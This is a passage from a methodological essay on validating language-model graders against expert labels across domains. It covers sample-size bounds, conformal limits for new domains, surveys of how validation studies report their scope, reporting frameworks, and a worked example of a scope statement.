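In that example, about 20 expert labels from the eleventh domain provide as much information about agreement there as the results from all ten other domains. Results from an unlimited number of other domains would provide only as much information as about 22 labels from the eleventh. A team that already has results from other domains can combine them with labels from the new domain, but with 65 new labels this narrows the interval only from about ±10 to ±8.5.

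*Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud et al., 2025) derives a bound on the number of labels needed to estimate the intraclass correlation between grader and experts to a chosen precision. The bound assumes normally distributed scores, a fairly large sample and a correlation that isn't close to 1. A poor grader takes more labels to measure than a good one. Under the standard large-sample formula, estimating the correlation to within 0.1 takes about 50 labels if its true value is 0.8, 100 if it is 0.7, and 215 if it is 0.5.

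They also compared seven ways of choosing which items to label. Grouping similar items and sampling from each group worked best. The abstract reports that precision improved by up to 41% over random sampling, but the researchers' poster gives 31%.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) takes this further by using other language models to choose the items. The method draws 20 random sets of items and calculates how well the grader agrees with the other models on each set. Experts then label the set where that agreement is closest to the agreement over all the items. In tests on 15 sets of human ratings, with budgets of 5 to 50 labels, the method needed 32.5% fewer labels on average than random selection to reach the same accuracy. In a medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which saved $1,042 at $500 an hour and five minutes per label.

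That is an average over many trials. In a single trial, the method came closer to the truth than random selection only 54% of the time, and with 50 labels it had hardly any advantage. It also relies on the grader's disagreements with other models resembling its disagreements with experts, which could fail in a new domain if all the models make the same mistakes. The researchers deliberately accept bias to get a smaller average error. This can make sense for a quick check of agreement, but a random sample is safer for correcting an average.

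### Limits for a single item

Correcting the average doesn't make individual marks accurate. With an R² of 0.7 and expert marks that have a standard deviation of 12, a mark predicted from the grader's score will typically differ from the expert's by 6.6 points. With an R² of 0.3, it will differ by 10. The university can report the average for the whole exam, but it shouldn't use the predicted marks to decide whether a student near the pass mark has passed.

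A few expert labels from the new domain can, however, tighten the limit on how far the grader's mark for one answer may be from an expert's. The conformal method for an unseen group sets this limit without any labels from that group, but the limit tends to be very wide. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends that method to use a few observations from the new group.

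Because the new group is incomplete and the others aren't, the method picks one of the larger groups at random, removes it, and treats the new group as though it will eventually have as many observations as the removed one. It uses half of the new group's observations to adjust the predictions to that group, for example by correcting for a grader that is too generous there, and the other half to help set the limit. Only the observations still missing from the new group count as infinite errors.

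Mallick and colleagues tested the method on the incomes of recent immigrants in different areas of California, using data from 20 areas to make predictions in another. With no observations from the new area, the older method's 90% intervals were about $531,000 wide on average. With five observations, the new method's intervals were $316,000 wide, and with twenty they were $175,000 wide, 67% narrower than the older method's. They still covered 94% of incomes. Ordinary conformal prediction using only the twenty local observations gave intervals $211,000 wide, so data from the other areas still helped.

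With ten earlier subjects of 50 essays each, the older method couldn't give a finite 95% limit for a new subject. Under the new method's formula, 34 expert-marked essays from the new subject would be enough to give a finite limit, but that limit would be close to the largest gap in the data.

The guarantee assumes that the new group is like a random draw from the same population as the others and that a group's size is unrelated to its contents. Like the older method's guarantee, it holds on average and doesn't show which marks are wrong.

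### When local labels are the cheaper choice

Every new domain needs its own experts, and they are the main cost. At the medical rate above, 65 labels would cost about $2,700, plus the cost of finding them. If a domain has only 80 answers, the experts might as well mark all of them.

A company whose chatbot answers questions on thousands of topics can't hire experts for each one. It could have experts label a random sample of all the answers, with each topic represented roughly in proportion to its use, and use those labels to correct the grader's overall average. This wouldn't give a reliable figure for any single topic. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) extends the correction to many averages at once, which should help when each topic has only a few labels.

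Experts also have to label a new sample if the work being graded changes, for instance because a new AI system writes the answers, since the old labels no longer represent that work. If only the grader changes, the builders can run the new version on the items that experts have already labelled and recalculate the correction, provided they don't tune the new version on those labels. This costs almost nothing and would catch a shift like the 133 points that Sunkavalli found after a model update.

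The corrected average still depends on which experts supplied the labels, because Kim's method treats their ratings as the gold standard and does not correct for unreliable or inconsistent raters.

For a single known domain, collecting local labels is usually cheaper than a wider validation. The costs are closer for someone who plans to use a grader in many domains. Suppose finding experts for a domain costs as much as labelling 50 items. In the earlier example, estimating average agreement to within five points took 19 domains. With 50 items in each, that validation would cost as much as 1,900 labels, including the cost of finding experts. Collecting 65 labels in a new domain would cost as much as 115 on the same basis, so local labelling is cheaper for up to 16 domains, and it gives a separate result for each. For 17 or more, the general validation is cheaper and other people can use its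 results too, but it still gives only an average.

Local labels are least useful when domains are very similar, like the questions from one English test that Gayed studied. If the between-domain spread were 2 points instead of 8.6, it would take about 400 labels in a new domain to estimate agreement there as precisely as you already could from a large study of the other domains.

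## How validation studies report their scope, and how they could

A team deciding whether to collect labels in its own domain or rely on earlier results needs to know how much the grader's agreement with experts varied across domains. It can learn this only from validation studies that name their domains and report a result for each. Surveys of practice suggest that many studies omit even more basic information.

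### What the surveys count

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* covers 49 studies published up to January 2026. The 36 studies that involved human evaluators had a median of three. The review counts the other 13 as having none, but "none reported" would be more accurate, because the supplement names 12 of the 13, and the review's list of studies gives zero evaluators for five of those and "not specified" for the other seven.

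These figures count people, not domains. The review sorts studies by specialty (for example, 22 covered general medicine or several specialties, and six covered radiology) and by clinical task, but its tables don't show how many specialties or tasks each study used to validate its grader. Two of the 49 studies tested for differences between specialties, which is the closest figure the review gives.

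The number of experts is a poor substitute for the number of domains. The review puts five studies in its top class, those with 20 or more evaluators. One of them, Szymanski and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with dietitians and psychologists, covered two fields, with 25 pairs of answers in each. Another, the medical benchmark MedHELM, had 49 clinicians from 14 specialties. That is an average of 3.5 clinicians per specialty, about the same as the median for a whole study.

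The review also reports that agreement was 0.82 to 0.93 on structured tasks such as documentation and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. I wouldn't rely on this gap, because each range mixes different measures. The structured range seems to combine an intraclass correlation of 0.82, percent agreements of 82% and 92%, and a figure of 93% that the supplement describes as the share of usable outputs. The low end of the other range is an intraclass correlation. The reviewers advise caution in comparing the figures and found the studies too few and too varied for a meta-analysis. So these 49 studies in a single field don't give an estimate of the between-domain spread.

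Other omissions make it hard to tell which grader a result describes. Two-fifths of the studies didn't publish their prompts, and none checked whether the grader's performance stayed the same over time.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes similar habits outside medicine, drawing partly on a 2025 literature review by Chehbouni and other co-authors. Researchers often name a grader only as "ChatGPT", without a version. They usually defend its validity by reporting a correlation with human judgments. They also tend to assume that earlier studies have validated the grader and that it needs no further check on a new task. Chehbouni and colleagues call the resulting overconfidence an "illusion of generalizability", a phrase from a critique of cognitive science. They don't say how common each habit is, and they don't count domains either.

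### Three validation appendices from 2026

Three recent papers show what such reporting looks like in practice. They are illustrations, not a representative sample.

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained language models on human preferences in one domain and tested them in another. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents remember long records of their own actions. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether models refuse to help with scientific misconduct. All three used a language model as the grader and checked it against people.

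| Study | Domains | Items labelled | Human raters | Agreement by domain | Conclusion about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karouzos and colleagues | two online forums | 60 pairs of answers per forum | three volunteers per forum | yes | agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other |
| Zhao and colleagues | six sets of tasks | 50 answers per set | at least two per answer | no | shows "reliable alignment with human judgment" |
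| Meguimtsop and colleagues | five framings, ten types of misconduct and three fields in the benchmark | 1,000 responses | three | not in the main text | "generally aligns well with human judgment" |

The smallest of the three studies has the most informative breakdown. The grader, GPT-5-nano, agreed with the three volunteers 71% of the time on average on questions from an engineering forum, and the volunteers agreed with each other 69% of the time. On a cooking forum, the figures were 72% and 77%. The breakdown matters because the paper compares models' success rates between the two forums, and a grader that was more accurate on one would distort the comparison. There is no sign of such a difference, although with 60 pairs each volunteer's figure has a margin of error of at least 10 points.

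The same grader also scored summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. For those, the paper cites human checks of GPT-4, a different model, by two earlier teams. Chehbouni and colleagues describe this habit, and a reader who looked only at the forum results would miss it.

Karouzos and colleagues also noticed that some models answered cooking questions like engineers, explaining a roast turkey in terms of heat and fat management, and that the grader often rated these answers just as helpful. They suspect that their success rates give too little weight to whether an answer suits its field. The human check was unlikely to settle this because the volunteers weren't required to know either subject. A scope statement should therefore specify what kind of people supplied the reference judgments.

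In the memory benchmark, the grader compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct or incorrect. It matched the human label on 278 of 300 answers (92.7%). Zhao and colleagues reported their results better than most of the studies described so far, because they published the full two-by-two table of verdicts. From that table, a reader can calculate that kappa was 0.83 and that the grader accepted 7 of the 95 wrong answers and rejected 15 of the 205 right ones.

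But the table pools all six sets. The 22 disagreements could be spread evenly, or they could all come from one set, in which case agreement would be 56% there and 100% in the other five. The researchers sampled 50 answers from each set, so they must have the per-set numbers that would show which is true.

All 300 answers also came from a single model, GPT-5.2. One of the benchmark's main comparisons tests memory systems built on Qwen3-32B, which is also the grader. The validation therefore did not test how the grader scores answers from its own model.

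The misconduct benchmark has the largest sample and the highest human agreement. The main grader, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.857 with the consensus of three people, whose pairwise kappas were between 0.852 and 0.894. The domains are hard to count because the main text describes the sample as stratified but doesn't say which variables define the strata. The benchmark covers ten types of misconduct in three fields and words each request in five ways, ranging from harmless to openly or covertly improper. Together these make 150 cells, with an average of fewer than seven labelled responses per cell.

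A pooled kappa can be high partly because refusal rates differ so much between framings. Models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests and 28.3% of the most covert ones. If those rates are correct, a program that read none of the responses, and simply labelled every response to an overt request a refusal and every response to a covert one compliance, would have a kappa of 0.51 on an equal mix of the two. GPT-5.5 clearly does much more than that, but its kappa on covert requests alone would be more useful, because the paper's headline result comes from those requests.

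The main finding probably still holds. If the labels are split about evenly, a kappa of 0.857 means roughly 93% agreement, and errors of that size can't explain a gap of 51 points. The paper also reports that refusal rates in the three scientific fields differ by at most 7.2 points. A grader slightly more lenient in one field could create or hide a difference like that, so this result depends more on validating the grader in each field.

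### What the guidance asks for

The healthcare review ends with its own framework, MedJUDGE, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses. A grader used only in research can rely on experts from one site. One that directly affects patient care needs specialists from several institutions, a replication across sites, and separate panels for developing and validating the grader. MedJUDGE also calls for validation "across relevant clinical specialties", but it doesn't specify a number.

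The review also doesn't set a fixed number of experts. It recommends adding them one at a time until agreement changes by less than about 0.05. This rule stops too early, because each new expert has less influence on the average than the one before. Suppose a grader's kappa with individual experts has a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding a third expert to two would change the average kappa by less than 0.05 nearly four times in five. The rule would then usually stop at three, the median that the review calls insufficient. The same problem would arise if builders added domains until the average stabilized.

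*LLJ Cards* is more detailed on reporting. It consists of 45 questions on five "cards", which researchers fill in as they design, test and use a grader. The questions that bear most on scope ask for:

- the domain of application and the task (questions 1 and 3)
- where the items come from, what they cover, and whether they were collected for another purpose (6)
- whether criteria borrowed from another task have been validated for this one (16)
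- how the researchers built the test set, and whether it includes hard cases (20 and 21)
- the grader's version and the date of access (32)
- results that are not only averages (39), the limits of the evaluation (41), and plans for maintaining or retiring the grader (42).

A researcher who answered all of these would give readers far more information than any of the three appendices contains. But none of the 45 questions is about how many domains, items or experts the validation covered, or how well the experts agreed, so a researcher who studied one domain could fill in every card.

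Chehbouni and colleagues suggest that the pilot data include both a random sample and difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but the two parts need separate results, as with domains chosen for their difficulty. They also let the same pilot data be used both to tune the grader and to assess its validity, which will tend to make the agreement figure for the chosen grader too high, as with Bloom. None of the questions covers whether the final figure comes from labels that weren't used for tuning.

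The main idea behind the cards comes from educational testing. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whom Chehbouni and colleagues cite, argued that validity belongs to an interpretation of test scores in a particular context, not to the test itself. Three American professional associations take the same view in their joint *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which ask test developers to give a rationale and evidence for each intended use. Anyone who wants to use a test in a way that hasn't been validated has to justify the new use.

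Michael Kane, a test theorist, turned this view into a procedure. The developer first writes out the chain of inferences that leads from a person's performance to a decision, then checks each one. The chain usually has four inferences. The first goes from the performance to a score, the second generalizes from that score to similar tasks, the third extrapolates to performance outside the test, and the fourth leads to a decision, such as awarding a licence. More ambitious interpretations need more evidence, and the weakest inference deserves the most attention.

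For a grader, the chain of inferences might run from the labelled items to new items, then to other domains, and finally to the decision to replace an examiner. Kane's approach allows the step to other domains but requires researchers to write it down. If they write that the grader will also work in contract law, for example, they may notice that they have no evidence for it.

It seems fair to require new users to justify new uses of a grader, since its developer can't foresee them all. But users need the grader's results for each domain to do this, and only the developer has those results, so the developer has to publish them.

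None of MedJUDGE, *LLJ Cards*, Kane or the testing standards sets a minimum number of domains, or calls for an estimate of how much results vary between domains or a predicted range for the next domain. The only minimum described so far is the four domains that Chen and colleagues set for their own experiment.

I think leaving out a minimum number of domains is defensible, because the right number depends on how much agreement varies across domains and on what the researchers want to claim. Builders could also satisfy a fixed minimum by choosing four easy subjects. Leaving out the spread in agreement is harder to defend, since researchers who cover at least a few domains can estimate it from data they already have.

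### A scope statement for the ten-domain example

Below is a possible scope statement for the imaginary study with 10 domains of 50 items each. The agreement figures are the same as before, and the other details are invented.

> The grader gives pass-or-fail verdicts on written answers in undergraduate exams. This result applies to the 400 courses in one university's 2026 catalogue that set such exams. A computer randomly drew ten of these courses, then 50 answers from each course's latest exam. The builders had fixed the grader's instructions before they saw any of these answers. In each course, two examiners who teach the subject marked all 50 answers independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts. The first examiner's verdict is the reference. The second examiner agreed with it on 87% of answers, and the grader agreed with it on 80% (95% confidence interval for the average over all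 400 courses: 73% to 87%). The grader's agreement was 90% in statistics, 88% in accounting, 86% in cell biology, 85% in microeconomics, 84% in organic chemistry, 82% in psychology, 80% in contract law, 78% in modern history, 72% in philosophy and 55% in circuit design. In one further course from the catalogue, agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 100%. Nine of the ten courses met the 70% standard the university had set in advance, but up to 39% of all 400 courses could fall short of it. Disagreement between the examiners doesn't explain the low result in circuit design, because they agreed on 90% of answers there. Most of the grader's errors in that course involved drawn diagrams, and nobody has tested it on other courses that use diagrams. These results are for the model version of 3 March 2026 with the published instructions. They don't cover later versions, other universities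 or answers written by AI.

The statement takes about 300 words. An abstract has room for only one sentence, which can still state the main limits: "In ten courses drawn at random from 400, the grader agreed with an examiner on 80% of answers, with agreement ranging from 55% to 90% by course."

Each part gives a new user information they would otherwise have to guess. The range of 59% to 100% and the bound of 39% rest on different assumptions, so both are useful.

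Excluding circuit design and reporting only the other nine courses would be misleading, because the builders would have chosen the exclusion after seeing the score. They could reasonably restrict the grader to courses without diagrams, but they would have to show on newly sampled courses that this rule removes the bad results.

The statement would change with the study's design. If the university planned to use the grader only in these ten courses, it could leave out the range for a further course. If the builders had picked ten courses whose examiners were willing to help, they would have to say so, and I would leave out the bound of 39%.

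### The cost of full reporting

A researcher with 60 pairs of answers and a few volunteers might object that all this is excessive for a human check, which is often a page in an appendix to a paper about something else. If journals required ten domains, two experts in each and a long form, small teams might skip validation altogether, which would be worse than a modest check with a vague conclusion.

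The objection is valid for some of the guidance. Answering 45 questions is a lot of work for a check that took an afternoon, and *LLJ Cards* doesn't say which answers matter most. MedJUDGE requires specialists from several hospitals for the riskiest uses, and few academic groups could recruit them.

This objection is much weaker against a scope statement, because most of the statement describes data that the researchers already have. Zhao and colleagues would need to add six numbers to report agreement by set. Karouzos and colleagues would need one sentence to say that they had not checked their grader on summaries. Naming the model version, the source of the items and how the domains were chosen takes almost no work if the researchers recorded them at the time.

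The second examiner is the main expense, since marking all 500 answers twice doubles the number of labels. A cheaper design would have a second examiner mark only the course with the lowest agreement, which adds 50 labels, or about $2,100 at the medical rate used earlier. This would show whether examiners also disagree in that course, but it wouldn't measure agreement between examiners in the others.

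A better objection to reporting every domain separately is that small groups of items can show low agreement by chance. Suppose a grader's true agreement with experts is 80% in every topic, and a study has four items in each of 25 topics, as PRBench might have had. On average, four or five topics would show agreement of 50% or less. A reader could easily mistake these for real weaknesses, and a developer might waste weeks trying to fix them.

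Researchers in this position can group the topics into a few larger domains before looking at the scores, or report counts, such as "two of four", instead of percentages. They can also publish a file that lists each item's domain, the expert's label and the grader's label, with one row per item. For the memory benchmark, that would be 300 rows. Researchers may be unable to share exam answers or medical records for privacy reasons, but the domains and labels are usually less sensitive, and readers can use them to compute agreement in each domain with whatever measure they prefer.

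Such files would also make small studies easier to pool, even if their authors had reported different measures of agreement.

A team running a small study can also claim less, which reduces the evidence it needs. By Kane's reasoning, a team that claims only that its grader matched three volunteers on 60 pairs from a cooking forum needs no further domains. It is reasonable to ask for more evidence if the team claims that the grader matches human judgment in general.
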